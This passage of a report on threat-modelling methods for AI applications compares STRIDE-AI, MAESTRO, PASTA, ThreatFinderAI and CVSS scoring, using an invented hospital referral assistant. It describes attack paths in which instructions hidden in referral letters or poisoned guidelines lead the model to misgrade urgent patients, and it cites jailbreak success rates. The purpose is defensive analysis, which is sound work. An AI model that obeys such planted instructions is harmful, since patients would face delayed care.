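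The 2022 paper's failure mode for an inference, meaning a model's output, is high entropy, or conveying little information. This doesn't cover the model's mistake either, because a confident but wrong "routine" still conveys plenty of information. The hospital could record both failures in the third step and lose them in the fourth, so it should keep the list from the third step even where no threat matches.

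### AI-as-a-Service and ADMIn

Later methods divide the system differently. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviews eight publications on threat modelling for AI and tries three of the methods on a small company's software. Four of the eight publications add AI assets to the data flow diagram.

Gülen, Tuna and colleagues (2024) wrote *Threat Modeling of AI-as-a-Service Framework* for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, which they expect to offer AI to customers as a service. According to Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, the method uses an ordinary data flow diagram, groups assets under data, model, environment and process, and lists STRIDE threats and possible defences for each group. The environment group is useful for the hospital because it directs attention to the machines and networks that everything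 else runs on.

ADMIn stands for attacks on dataset, model and input. It takes the attacker's point of view and groups known attacks by these three surfaces. This makes it quick to learn, but the hospital would get less from it than an organisation that trains its own model, because the company that runs the model controls most of the model surface. The hospital would be left with the guideline index, which is loosely a dataset, and the letters. Booking and the log have no obvious place in ADMIn.

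### ThreatFinderAI and its test

ThreatFinderAI is the only one of the three that comes with software. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) sets out its seven steps. The user names the asset and the property that matter most, then draws the system with a set of 72 symbols, one for each AI asset in a catalogue from the EU's cybersecurity agency. The tool identifies the assets from these symbols and looks up threats to them in three public collections. The user decides which threats apply, picks defences from the tool's suggestions and, if the business wants a figure, estimates the remaining losses.

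Von der Assen and colleagues tested the tool on a platform for sharing clinical data and training models on it. Four experts, two in conventional security, one in AI security and one in data science, first built a threat model by hand and found 44 threats. The tool's collection of 96 threats included all 44. Seven other people, none of whom claimed to know about cybersecurity, then watched a video tutorial and modelled the same platform with the tool. The experts judged that four of the seven had found every relevant threat. Three of these four had degrees in data science or software, and the fourth was a pharmacist who said they knew little or nothing about AI.

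That's an encouraging result for the pharmacist, but von der Assen and colleagues overstate it when they conclude that participants "effectively identified all potential threats", because three of the seven didn't. With so few people, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 25% and 84%. The test was also generous, because the collection already contained every threat on the experts' list. Someone who drew the right assets and accepted every suggestion would have identified all of those threats, along with many that didn't matter. Von der Assen and colleagues say that users still have to discard the less relevant threats, but don't report how well the participants did so. No one attempted the task without the tool.

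The participants also rated the tool's ease of use on a standard scale from 0 to 100. Scores ranged from 45, given by a lawyer, to 85, with a mean of 62, which the paper calls acceptable. One of the two data scientists gave it 55 and disliked the diagram editor.

A second trial of the tool took place at a law firm that wanted a language model to draft objection letters. The firm chose customer data as its key asset and confidentiality as the key property. The tool found ten assets in the drawing and displayed four of them based on that choice. It suggested six threats to the customer data. The users set aside those that didn't apply or weren't new, which left two: sensitive data could leak through the prompt or appear in the output.

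Von der Assen and colleagues reason that the integrity of the letters mattered less because a legal adviser would check each one by hand, and they list "manual review of output" among the defences. The hospital could argue the same about its grades, giving their correctness a lower priority because a nurse checks every one. The threat model would then treat the nurse only as a defence that always works, and nobody would examine the check that justified the lower priority.

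The loss estimates deserve some caution too. The users estimated that copyrighted text in a letter would cause at most one legal dispute in ten years, costing between 200,000 and 300,000 Swiss francs. After 100,000 simulations, the tool's pessimistic figure was 582,141 francs, about the cost of two disputes. Some simulations will exceed the users' maximum because the tool draws the number of events from a Poisson distribution, which has no upper limit. But a fifth of the simulations reached or exceeded the pessimistic figure, even though the users were 95% confident in their estimate.

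### MAESTRO's seven layers

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published MAESTRO on its blog in February 2025. The name stands for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome, and the method is for agents, especially several of them working together. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, divides such a system into seven layers:

1. Foundation models, which supply the basic AI capability.
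2. Data operations, including databases and retrieval.
3. Agent frameworks, the software for building agents.
4. Deployment and infrastructure, such as servers and cloud services.
5. Evaluation and observability, which covers testing and monitoring.
6. Security and compliance, which cuts across all the others.
7. The agent ecosystem, where agents meet users and real applications.

The team goes through the threats to each layer and then looks for attacks that cross layers. Huang's claim that STRIDE lacks the scope to deal with data poisoning is too strong, since a check for tampering easily found the reworded guideline. Many of his own threats are STRIDE categories applied to different layers. Denial of service, for instance, appears separately in layers 2, 3, 4 and 5. His argument is stronger for agents that affect each other, such as trading agents that collude to move a price, because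 such a system may have no faulty component to find. The hospital has one model and no other agents, so this part of MAESTRO does not apply to it.

Shostack criticises MAESTRO for taking a lot of effort to learn and not aligning with the four questions. The first criticism is easy to believe. Layer 7 alone has 13 threats, including fake reviews in agent marketplaces and manipulation of agents' prices, and someone at the hospital would have to read them all even though most don't apply. The *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, a guide to applying the framework, has ten phases. In the sixth, the team considers four risk factors in each of seven layers, which is 28 combinations before anyone looks at how the layers interact.

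The other complaint is only partly fair to that guide. In phases 1 to 5, the team mostly establishes what it is working on. It identifies what can go wrong in phase 6 and plans what to do about it in phase 7. In phases 8 and 9, it checks whether the defences exist in the code and what risk remains. These checks partly answer "Did we do a good job?", but a team could complete both phases without asking whether it had searched for threats well. The guide also requires five phases of preparation before the team looks for threats.

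### Where the hospital's components go

The table below classifies everything in the hospital's diagram under each of the five schemes. Some placements are debatable because the schemes' designers had other systems in mind.

| Part of the hospital's system | STRIDE-AI (Mauri and Damiani) | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI | MAESTRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referring practice | Actors | None | None | Actor | 7 |
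| Intake | Processes | Process | Inputs | Procedure | 3 |
| Prompt assembly | Processes | Process | Inputs | Procedure | 3, with the system prompt in 2 |
| Hosted model | Models | Model | Models | Model | 1 |
| Booking | Processes | Process | None | Procedure | 3, with the nurse's screen in 5 |
| Guideline index | Data | Data | Datasets | Data | 2 |
| Log | Data | Data | None | Data | 5 |
| Contents of the eight data flows | Data | Data | Inputs, for the letter only | Data | The layers that each flow connects |
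| Nurse | Actors | None | None | Actor | 7 |
| Nurse's judgement of the grade | None | None | None | None | Partly in 5 and 7 |

The table has no entry for MAESTRO's layer 4 or for the AI-as-a-Service group called environment, because the hospital's diagram shows what the software does but leaves out the servers, the network and the account with the company that runs the model. Layer 6 is also empty, because the diagram omits the system that signs the nurse in. Someone with the password to the hospital's cloud account could read every letter without using any of the eight flows. A team that prefers STRIDE could still use the layers to check quickly whether its diagram is complete.

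MAESTRO also comes closest to including the nurse's judgement. Huang's original mentions over-reliance once among the threats to layers 2 to 7, as a possible result of misleading descriptions of what an agent can do. The *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* goes further by including in layer 5 the screens where people review an agent's work, and its checklist for that layer covers whether the reviewers can keep up. Layer 1 includes the risk of hallucination, which is plausible but false output from a model, and layer 7 includes the manipulation of people's trust.

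So a hospital that worked through the guide would probably notice the forty letters waiting for the nurse, but it might not connect them with the missing warning sign. The guide's only pattern that starts with a hallucination ends with the misuse of a tool, and its pattern for overwhelmed reviewers also involves someone manipulating their trust. Neither covers a model error that a tired nurse then misses, with no one acting maliciously. The team would have to think of that case under "cascading trust failure", a pattern that spans all the layers and is broad enough to cover almost anything.

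### Business assets and system assets

All five schemes sort the parts of a system. Some security analysts also consider what those parts are for. They distinguish system assets, which are components such as a model or database, from business assets, which are the information, processes or capabilities that the components serve. In the hospital, the guideline index is a system asset, and the ability to see urgent patients first is a business asset. That ability can fail even when every component works as its designers intended.

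Karagjaur's master's thesis at the University of Tartu in Estonia, *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems* (2025), builds this distinction into a threat model for language models. Karagjaur drew 13 classes of attack, with 24 variants, from 45 academic and other sources. The threat model links these to business and system assets, lists each asset's security requirements and suggests countermeasures. Readers can look all of this up on an interactive web page. Von der Assen and colleagues had applied their threat modelling framework to the law firm's language model system a year earlier, although Karagjaur claims that nobody had yet developed or adapted one for such systems.

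To check the result, Karagjaur compared the threat model with Mistral Small 3.1, a language model that anyone can download, and reported a completeness score of 0.93 out of 1. The score measures how well the system assets in the threat model match the components of the real system. Six of the seven components were fully represented. Half a mark for the seventh would give 6.5 out of 7, or 0.93.

This is a reasonable check that the diagram describes something real, but "completeness" is a misleading name for it. The score measures whether the assets in the threat model exist in the system, so it would not fall if the threat model left out one of Mistral's components. A threat model with a single asset, "the model", would score a perfect 1. The score also does not measure how many of the possible threats Karagjaur found.

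Karagjaur also tried 100 jailbreak prompts on the same model. Of the prompts that applied, 78% produced harmful output, compared with 70% when an official safety measure was switched on. That drop could be due to chance. The test confirms, as most people would expect, that jailbreaks are a real threat to this model, but it didn't cover the other 12 classes of attack.

The thesis is less helpful on the hospital's business assets. Its chapter on business assets relates attacks to training data, input data, model parameters, the model's operational data, intellectual property, input embeddings (the numerical form in which a model handles text) and the model development process. These assets matter most to a company that makes language models. The hospital owns hardly any of them apart from the letters, which are input data.

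It would have to write its own list of assets. The ability to see urgent patients first would go near the top, with a note of everything it depends on, including the index, the model, booking, and the nurse, who has to notice when the proposed grade is wrong.

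## Process methods and the scoring of risk

PASTA starts with the purpose of the referral service. A team could answer all 59 STRIDE questions without mentioning that purpose. Tony UcedaVélez and Marco Morana presented PASTA in 2015 as an alternative to Microsoft's method. PASTA has seven stages, and each stage after the first uses the results of earlier ones.

### PASTA's seven stages at the hospital

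The middle column of this table follows *PASTA Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), a chapter from a university course. The hospital's results are invented.

| Stage | What the team does | What it might produce at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the objectives | States what the business needs, which laws apply and which data needs protection | "Patients with warning signs are seen within two weeks"; health privacy law; the referral letters |
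| 2. Define the technical scope | Lists the components, the outside software they depend on and the points an attacker could reach | Intake, booking and the rest, plus the cloud account and the company that runs the model |
| 3. Decompose the application | Draws the parts and their connections, and records users' roles and permissions | The data flow diagram, with a note that a nurse may change a grade |
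| 4. Analyse the threats | Matches known attacks to the points an attacker could reach | Hidden instructions in letters; stolen passwords |
| 5. Analyse vulnerabilities | Examines the code, tests the system and looks up known flaws | Intake keeps white text; one person can edit a guideline without a second approval |
| 6. Model the attacks | Links threats to vulnerabilities in attack trees | A tree with "urgent patient booked as routine" at the top |
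| 7. Analyse risk and impact | Works out what the business could lose and how to reduce it | A ranked list of risks, with a defence for each |

STRIDE per element gives a team a list of questions, but its chart doesn't rank the answers by importance. PASTA is meant to end with a ranking that the team can trace back to the first stage. The comparison is a little unfair to STRIDE, which covers only part of the process that PASTA covers. The course chapter matches PASTA's fourth stage to the threat identification step in Microsoft's method, and its first and fifth stages to other parts of Microsoft's development process. A hospital could therefore work through the 59 questions during PASTA's fourth stage.

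It probably should, because PASTA's fourth stage relies on analysts' insight, reports of real attacks and lists of known ones. The course chapter points out that this approach can miss threats that arise from a system's unique design. The duplicate sales at Fabrikam are an example, since no report of other companies' break-ins would have mentioned them.

VerSprite's *Understanding the 7 Stages of PASTA Threat Modeling* describes what experienced teams bring to each stage. At stage 1, they use estimates of what an outage would cost, and at stage 4, they use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. At stage 5, they look for evidence that attackers exploit a flaw, because fewer than 5% of published flaws are ever confirmed to have been exploited. Attack trees at stage 6 are more convincing if somebody then tries the attack.

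All this takes a lot of work. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a method for organisations with scattered teams and systems, calls PASTA heavyweight and dependent on expertise. VerSprite, a security firm with no obvious reason to put customers off, admits that a small team is unlikely to do everything for every system, and that PASTA's documentation doesn't specify a minimum version. It also has no data on whether the full version gives better results than a light one. The hospital has only one assistant to examine, so it could probably complete most of the stages.

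### Where the nurse drops out

The objective at stage 1 depends on the nurse as much as on any component. Patients with warning signs won't be seen within two weeks if nurses keep confirming wrong grades.

By stage 3, the nurse is recorded as a role with permissions. The record shows that a nurse may change a grade, but not whether a nurse with forty letters left will notice that one is wrong. At stage 4, the team looks for attackers, so it doesn't count the model leaving out a warning sign by mistake as a threat. At stage 5, the team checks code and databases of software flaws, neither of which would show that a nurse is tired. The attack tree at stage 6 therefore has no threat or vulnerability to include. Stage 7 can put a cost on a delayed diagnosis, but only if the earlier stages have identified the risk.

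The team can still carry the nurse's judgement through the process when using PASTA. NIST's definition of a vulnerability covers weaknesses in procedures, so the team could list "forty letters per shift" at stage 5. It could also return to each objective at stage 7 and ask what else would defeat it. But someone has to remember to do this, because the usual inputs to the middle stages all concern attackers and software.

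### Keeping the threat model current with ThreMoLIA

A threat model goes out of date when the system changes. If the company that runs the hospital's model installs a new version, or somebody adds old referral letters to the guideline index, the results from stage 2 onwards may be wrong. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) proposes using a language model to keep up with such changes. The researchers are developing the idea with an industrial partner, for applications that also contain language models.

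The proposed tool has four parts. The first collects design documents, diagrams, earlier threat models and, once the application is running, monitoring data. The second searches this collection for relevant material. The third combines the results with instructions for the language model, which drafts the threat model. The fourth checks the draft and gives it a "health score". When developers add a component, the tool would regenerate the threat model for people to review at their next session.

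Checking is the hardest part. A program can easily confirm that a draft has the right file format. To check the content, Jedrzejewski and colleagues plan to use metamorphic relations, which are rules about how the output should change when the input does. For example, removing the hospital's sign-in check from the description shouldn't reduce the number of spoofing threats. But they acknowledge that threat models have no established quality measure, so it is hard to know which rules matter or what a good health score would mean.

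Their evidence so far is one early trial, in which they described a simple application to ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, and asked for a threat model. ChatGPT offered to cover either the whole system or one component, and asked which framework to follow. They found this encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the finished tool would find the right threats.

They also warn that language models tend to prefer text that other language models wrote. Since the tool would draw on earlier threat models, an omission could pass from one version to the next. If the hospital's first version left out the nurse's judgement, every weekly version the tool generated could leave it out too.

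### An attack tree with invented numbers

An attack tree starts with a goal at the top and breaks it down into the steps that would achieve it. Some steps are alternatives (OR), and others must all happen (AND). *TRACE* points out that a tree shows how someone could reach a goal, but the analyst must choose the goal first. The hospital can derive a goal from PASTA's first stage by asking what would defeat the objective, which here would be an urgent patient being booked as routine.

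Suppose an urgent letter can end up graded "routine" in two ways. In path A, a corrupted guideline leads the model to propose "routine", and the nurse accepts the wrong grade. In path B, someone plants an instruction in the letter, the model follows it, and the nurse accepts the wrong grade. **All the numbers here are invented**, and the attack rates are probably much too high. Each number is the chance that a step happens for one urgent letter, given that the earlier steps in its path have happened.

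| Path | Steps, all of which must happen | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| A | Corrupted guideline (0.02) × nurse accepts (0.6) | 0.012 |
| B | Planted instruction (0.05) × model follows it (0.3) × nurse accepts (0.6) | 0.009 |

If the paths are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.012) × (1 − 0.009) ≈ 0.021

or about 21 urgent patients in every thousand. Now suppose the hospital halves the nurse's acceptance of wrong grades, from 0.6 to 0.3. Path A falls to 0.006, path B to 0.0045 and the total to about 0.0105. That is slightly better than eliminating planted instructions altogether, which would leave path A's 0.012.

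The nurse matters so much because the same step appears in both paths. This also means the paths are not quite independent, since the nurse makes only one decision about each letter even if both attacks affect it. Counting that decision once gives 0.0208 instead of 0.0209, so the error is negligible here. A bigger worry is that 0.6 may not apply to both paths, because a nurse might be more willing to accept a wrong grade when the summary cites a guideline for it.

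The tree could also include a third path in which the model misses a warning sign without being attacked and the nurse accepts the result. Attack trees normally contain only attackers' steps, but the goal in this tree is a loss, and the patient waits just as long whether or not anyone intended it.

### Nagaraja and Bahsi's attack trees

Two papers from 2026 build trees for the healthcare assistant that Nagaraja and Bahsi earlier analysed with STRIDE. The first, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026), considers three goals for an attacker: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records and disrupting access. It divides each attack into preconditions, the attack itself and its final impact. For instance, a precondition for planting an instruction through an outside knowledge base is that the system doesn't clean the text it retrieves.

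They score only the first goal in detail. It has five branches: prompt injection, badly managed sessions, errors in the component that coordinates tasks, tampering with the model, and interception of web traffic. They derive four risks from these branches and rate the likelihood and impact of each from 1 to 5.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
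| Corrupted medication advice | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedures | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's information affecting another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The likelihood is that of the most feasible attack path, and the other paths do not raise it. For misdiagnosis, the most feasible path is direct prompt injection, which takes little technical skill and no medical knowledge. The ratings are the authors' own judgements, and they leave checking them with doctors and security specialists to future work.

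However, the likelihood scale leaves out whether a doctor or patient will believe a wrong diagnosis, which they must do for it to cause harm. The scale reflects how much an attacker must know about clinical procedures and how hard the attack is technically. A likelihood of 4 therefore means that someone could easily get the assistant to produce a wrong diagnosis, and an impact of 5 means that a patient could die. Multiplying 4 by 5 assumes that the doctor or patient will certainly believe the diagnosis, which amounts to replacing the 0.6 in the hospital's tree with 1.

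### DREAD and CVSS

Security teams often use a ready-made scoring scheme such as DREAD, which stands for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. A team scores a threat from 1 to 10 on each and usually takes the average. The hospital might score an instruction hidden in a letter as 9, 4, 8, 2 and 7, for an average of 6. A colleague could argue that anyone who can hide one instruction can hide hundreds, and change the 2 for affected users to an 8. The average would rise to 7.2 although the threat had not changed.

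Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, their second paper, rejected DREAD because it lacks standardised scoring and has few links to real, published flaws. They preferred the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams widely use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. They used version 3.1, in which the first part of the score, exploitability, measures how easy an attack is:

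*E* = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

*AV* (attack vector) is highest when someone can attack over a network, and *AC* (attack complexity) is highest when the attack needs no special conditions. *PR* (privileges required) is highest when the attacker needs no account, and *UI* (user interaction) is highest when no legitimate user has to do anything. A second part of the score measures the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. When the harm stays within one system, the final score is the sum of the two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10.

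For the hidden instruction, the four values could be 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, which give an exploitability of 3.89. A severe effect on integrity alone adds 3.60, which brings the score to 7.5. But a nurse has to confirm the grade, so user interaction is "required". This lowers *UI* to 0.62, exploitability to 2.84 and the score to 6.5.

CVSS lowers the score by at most one point for the nurse's involvement because it has only two settings for user interaction. The score is therefore 6.5 whether nurses accept 30%, 60% or all of the wrong grades. In the attack tree, reducing the acceptance rate from 60% to 30% halved the risk.

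A CVSS score also depends on where the system runs. *LLM in the Middle* applies version 3.1 to several deployments and gives "impersonating the user" a score of 6.4 for an application with a model in the cloud. The score is 5.0 for a chatbot on the user's own device, because the attacker needs physical access to it or has to get malicious software onto it. A hospital that copied the lower score from a published list would underrate the threat to its cloud-hosted model.

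Ratings also depend on the scoring scheme. *LLM in the Middle* rates its threats with both CVSS and the OWASP Risk Rating, which scores twelve likelihood and impact factors from 0 to 9. Six threats are rated critical under OWASP and none under CVSS. OWASP's labels can also put threats in a different order from their numerical scores. When the review multiplied likelihood by impact, an attack that stops a model from using some of its capabilities scored about 33 but was labelled medium, while one that steals users' data scored about 24 but was labelled high.

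The review warns that its scores reflect its authors' interpretations. It also notes that CVSS can't capture the greater concern about insiders when another company owns the machines and the customer doesn't know who has access to them. This limitation matters for the hospital because an outside company runs its model.

### Attack-defence trees and the value of a human check

An attack-defence tree adds defences to the steps they make harder. For their second paper, Nagaraja and Bahsi kept the three goals from the first and gave each step the exploitability of a similar published flaw. They then combined the steps with two rules:

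- Where the attacker has alternatives, the group gets the highest exploitability, because the attacker will choose the easiest.
- Where the attacker needs every step, the path gets the lowest, because the hardest step holds the attacker up.

The impact is added once, at the top of the tree. For prompt injection, the attacker can reach the model in five ways, with exploitability scores from 2.07 to 3.89. The easiest is to take over a user's computer, which scores 3.89. The injection itself has the same score, so the path also scores 3.89, and adding the impact gives a final score of 7.5.

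Nagaraja and Bahsi score 15 branches across the three goals, and 13 get exactly 7.5. They explain that they chose serious attacks carried out over a network and assumed no defences, and that CVSS gives many such combinations the same score. They consider the changes in score after adding defences more informative. That's reasonable, but a hospital can't use the initial scores to decide which branch to deal with first.

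For prompt injection, they compare four sets of defences:

| Defences | Path exploitability | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Protect users' computers only | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| Protect all five ways in | 1.62 | 5.3 |
| Clean up and label the model's input | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| Protect all five ways in, and require human approval | 1.62 | 5.3 |

In the last row, human approval doesn't improve the score. It lowers the exploitability of the injection step to 1.62, but the ways in are already at 1.62, and the path's exploitability is the lower of the two. Nagaraja and Bahsi give human approval their highest cost level because of the staff it needs. They still think it makes the system safer as a last resort, though their model doesn't show this.

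Taking the lowest value is a sensible way to find the step that will give an attacker the most trouble, but it estimates poorly how often patients will come to harm, because two obstacles usually stop more attacks than one. If nurses catch 40% of the wrong grades that reach them, they do so however well the hospital protects its computers.

Another rule can make a system look safer than it is. The injection step counts as complex if most of the ways in are complex, or if there is a tie. Nagaraja and Bahsi call this treatment of ties conservative, but it lowers the risk score. In one of their examples, the attacker has two easy ways in and a defence makes one of them harder. The resulting tie makes the injection look harder, even though the attacker can still use the other way in.

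### Likelihood times impact

Microsoft argues that multiplying likelihood by impact doesn't work for systems at massive scale. In a product used worldwide, an event that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day. Multiplying a severe impact by such a small likelihood can falsely reassure a team and put pressure on it to dismiss the risk. Microsoft would rank risks by impact and use likelihood only to choose a response. For instance, people might handle rare but severe failures one at a time, while frequent failures need automatic controls.

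The example is correct, but the error comes from using the likelihood for a single interaction, one in a million, and not from multiplying. With a billion interactions a day, the team should expect a thousand such failures daily, and multiplying that number by the impact would put the failure at the top of the list. The hospital handles about 50,000 letters a year, so the same failure would occur there about once in 20 years. A ranking by impact alone would treat the two cases as equally urgent.

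Ranking by impact alone also produces many ties. A reworded guideline, a hidden instruction, a missed warning sign and a long outage could each lead to a patient's death, and the hospital can't work on all of them first. In practice, the two approaches may not differ much. If Nagaraja and Bahsi had ranked their four risks by impact alone, the only change would have been a tie between medication advice and unauthorised procedures.

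Microsoft has a better argument against scales from 1 to 5. On the scales in that paper, a life-threatening failure that almost never happens scores 1 × 5, and a harmless nuisance that happens almost all the time scores 5 × 1. The products are equal, even though a death is far more than five times as bad as a nuisance, because the scales rank outcomes without measuring how much worse one is than another. It is also easy to guess likelihoods, and a team that wants to launch its product has a reason to guess low.

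The hospital should still calculate risk as a product, but of real quantities. It should multiply the expected number of events per year by the harm each would do, and give a range to show how uncertain the estimate is. It should also follow Microsoft's advice to have a response plan for every threat, however unlikely. To estimate the number of wrongly graded patients, it would need to know how often nurses accept a wrong grade. Its log records how often they accept a grade, but not which of those grades were wrong.

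## How many threats the adapted methods find

A hospital can only score the threats its team has found. Researchers have tested plain STRIDE and several methods adapted for AI, and in most of these tests people missed many threats.

### Three methods on one company's email system

The fullest comparison of the adapted methods is the July 2026 study by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues. They searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, in June 2025 and narrowed the 337 results to 137 by title and abstract, then to eight by reading the full papers. They chose three methods from these papers for a trial. AI-as-a-Service lists STRIDE threats for groups of assets; ADMIn groups attacks by dataset, model and input; and ThreatFinderAI looks up threats in public collections.

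The researchers wanted methods already tried in a case study. They write that they had to relax this condition to admit ADMIn, but their table lists a case study for ADMIn and none for AI-as-a-Service. The mix-up doesn't affect the results. The search predated the 2026 version of STRIDE-AI, and MAESTRO wasn't eligible because it was published on a blog.

The trial used a small company's system that reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports for them. Its diagram has ten processes, seven data stores, 27 data flows and two external entities. According to the system's description, three of the processes use a language model, but the analysis covers four: reading PDFs, processing emails, preparing customer records and generating reports. It includes the data flows into and out of these four and leaves out the rest of the diagram.

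Leaving other programs out of the analysis saved work, but it also limited which threats the analysis could find. If another program relies too much on the model's output, the fault is in that program, so the analysis would miss it.

They didn't try plain STRIDE either. The chart used for the hospital would produce 166 questions for the company's whole diagram, or a few more if any of the data stores is a log. The paper calls STRIDE insufficient for the risks of generative AI, but without comparing the three methods with plain STRIDE, it can't show that any of them does better.

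### Coverage of OWASP's ten categories

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues matched the threats they found to OWASP's 2025 list of the ten leading risks for language-model applications. A tick in this table means they matched at least one threat to the category.

| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Sensitive information disclosure | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
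| Supply chain (flaws in models or software from outside) | | | |
| Data and model poisoning | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Improper output handling (other software uses the output unchecked) | | | |
| Excessive agency | | | |
| System prompt leakage | | | |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the index used for retrieval) | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Misinformation | | | |
| Unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
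| Covered, out of 9 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No method found threats in five of the nine applicable categories. The paper's claim that ThreatFinderAI gave the broadest support is true only of the number of places in the diagram where the researchers found threats. They found threats in 21 pairings of a category with a process or data flow using ThreatFinderAI, 18 using ADMIn and 15 using AI-as-a-Service.

AI-as-a-Service lists evasion attacks but not prompt injection. If the researchers had counted evasion as prompt injection, all three methods would have covered four categories. Their decision not to is debatable, because the paper describes evasion as manipulating outside input to change how the model behaves, which is close to a description of prompt injection. They did let ordinary tampering count as data poisoning, which AI-as-a-Service doesn't list either.

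They say they matched a threat to a category only when the match was clear, and they acknowledge that their own interpretation may have influenced the results. A less strict reader could have found more matches. For example, *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* pairs excessive agency with elevation of privilege, one of the STRIDE categories that AI-as-a-Service builds on.

The OWASP list is a convenient benchmark because practitioners wrote it for this kind of software, but it gives each category equal weight. A leaked system prompt might only embarrass the hospital, while misinformation could delay a cancer diagnosis. The list also has no category for repudiation, so a method would get no credit for finding that the hospital's log leaves out the referral letter.

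The OWASP list used for the comparison keeps changing. The 2023 edition, which *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses to classify threats, had a separate category for over-reliance. The 2025 edition has misinformation instead, and OWASP published a new list in August 2026, a month after the comparison. A score of four out of nine therefore applies only to one edition of the list and one company's system.

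### What seven developers thought

Seven members of the company's development team rated each method on seven criteria, such as whether it had identified important threats and how much effort regular use would take. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven, perhaps because it was the only one with software. ADMIn scored lower than AI-as-a-Service on several criteria, including whether it revealed threats that the team would have missed. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues suggest that ADMIn's focus on attacks against models was less relevant to a company that doesn't train its own.

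Every method got its lowest score for identifying socio-technical threats, meaning those that involve people as well as software. The researchers note that this agrees with their coverage table. But the developers who gave the scores hadn't applied the methods. They had read a report describing each method, its results and its coverage of the OWASP list, so they had already seen where coverage was missing. Their scores are useful as a first reaction from people who might have to use the methods, but they don't independently confirm the gap.

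Their comments are more informative. They valued the warnings about prompt injection, data poisoning and leaks of customer information. One developer said of leaks through cloud services, "we wouldn't have caught that on our own". They also wanted templates, a short training session and a connection to the system they already used to track work. A hospital's software team would probably ask for the same things.

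### How much people miss with plain STRIDE

The most detailed evidence on STRIDE itself comes from a university course, reported in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015). In the study, 57 master's students analysed a system for publishing newspapers online. In the first two years, 41 students worked in ten teams, using Microsoft's catalogue of threat trees. Two experts decided which branches applied to the system and checked the teams' reports against them.

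The average team spent 25 person-hours on the task, reported 21 correct threats and five incorrect ones, and missed 39. On average, 81% of the threats a team reported were correct (its precision), but it found only 36% of those it should have found (its recall). Results varied widely between teams. One found 53 threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. The median team found about a quarter of the threats it should have found. Teams that spent longer didn't reliably find more.

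The teams found an average of 1.8 correct threats per hour, excluding the time they spent writing up the results. In the third year, another 16 students analysed a version of the system that already had sign-in and access controls. Precision was 76% and recall was 31%, so the extra controls hadn't made the remaining threats easier to find.

Students might do worse than professionals, although these students had more training than most of Microsoft's own practitioners, who reportedly had two hours at most. More worryingly, the students found the method fairly easy and didn't seem to realise how much they had missed. A hospital team could be just as overconfident after finishing its 59 questions.

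STRIDE seemed to improve the students' work. In the third year, the teams wrote security requirements before and after using it. Before using it, no team dealt properly with how users would prove their identity, although the assignment had asked for this. Afterwards, they also considered how the system could prove its identity to customers, and they proposed that sessions should expire. But they'd had more time to think by then, and no group did the same exercise without STRIDE.

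Changing the way a team goes through the diagram may not help much. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) compared STRIDE per element with STRIDE per interaction, in which analysts consider each data flow together with the elements at its ends. Among 45 students, there was no significant difference between the variants in precision or in correct threats per hour. The data were also too weak to show that the variants were equivalent, so the hospital has no strong reason to prefer one over the other.

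Deciding what matters first may help more. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), an industrial case study, experts who considered risk before looking for threats found twice as many high-priority ones as experts using ordinary STRIDE. This supports starting with objectives, as PASTA does, though a single case study is weak evidence.

### Whether the diagram helps

Analysts also have to reject threats that aren't real. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 98 students in two countries a list of real and fabricated threats. The students considered data flow diagrams more useful when they also had sequence diagrams, which show the order in which parts of a system exchange messages. But when they had both, the data flow diagram made no significant difference to how well they told real threats from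 fabricated ones.

An example from *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024), the plan for a related experiment, suggests why. In one fabricated threat, an outsider with no privileges submits code to a GitHub repository. This sounds plausible, but GitHub lets owners set rules that block such changes. An ordinary data flow diagram would show the repository and the data going into it, but not the rules. Similarly, the hospital's diagram doesn't show that one person can edit a guideline without a second approval.

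A STRIDE team still needs to draw diagrams, because it uses them to produce its questions, whereas the students were checking threats that someone else had written.

### Tools tested against known flaws

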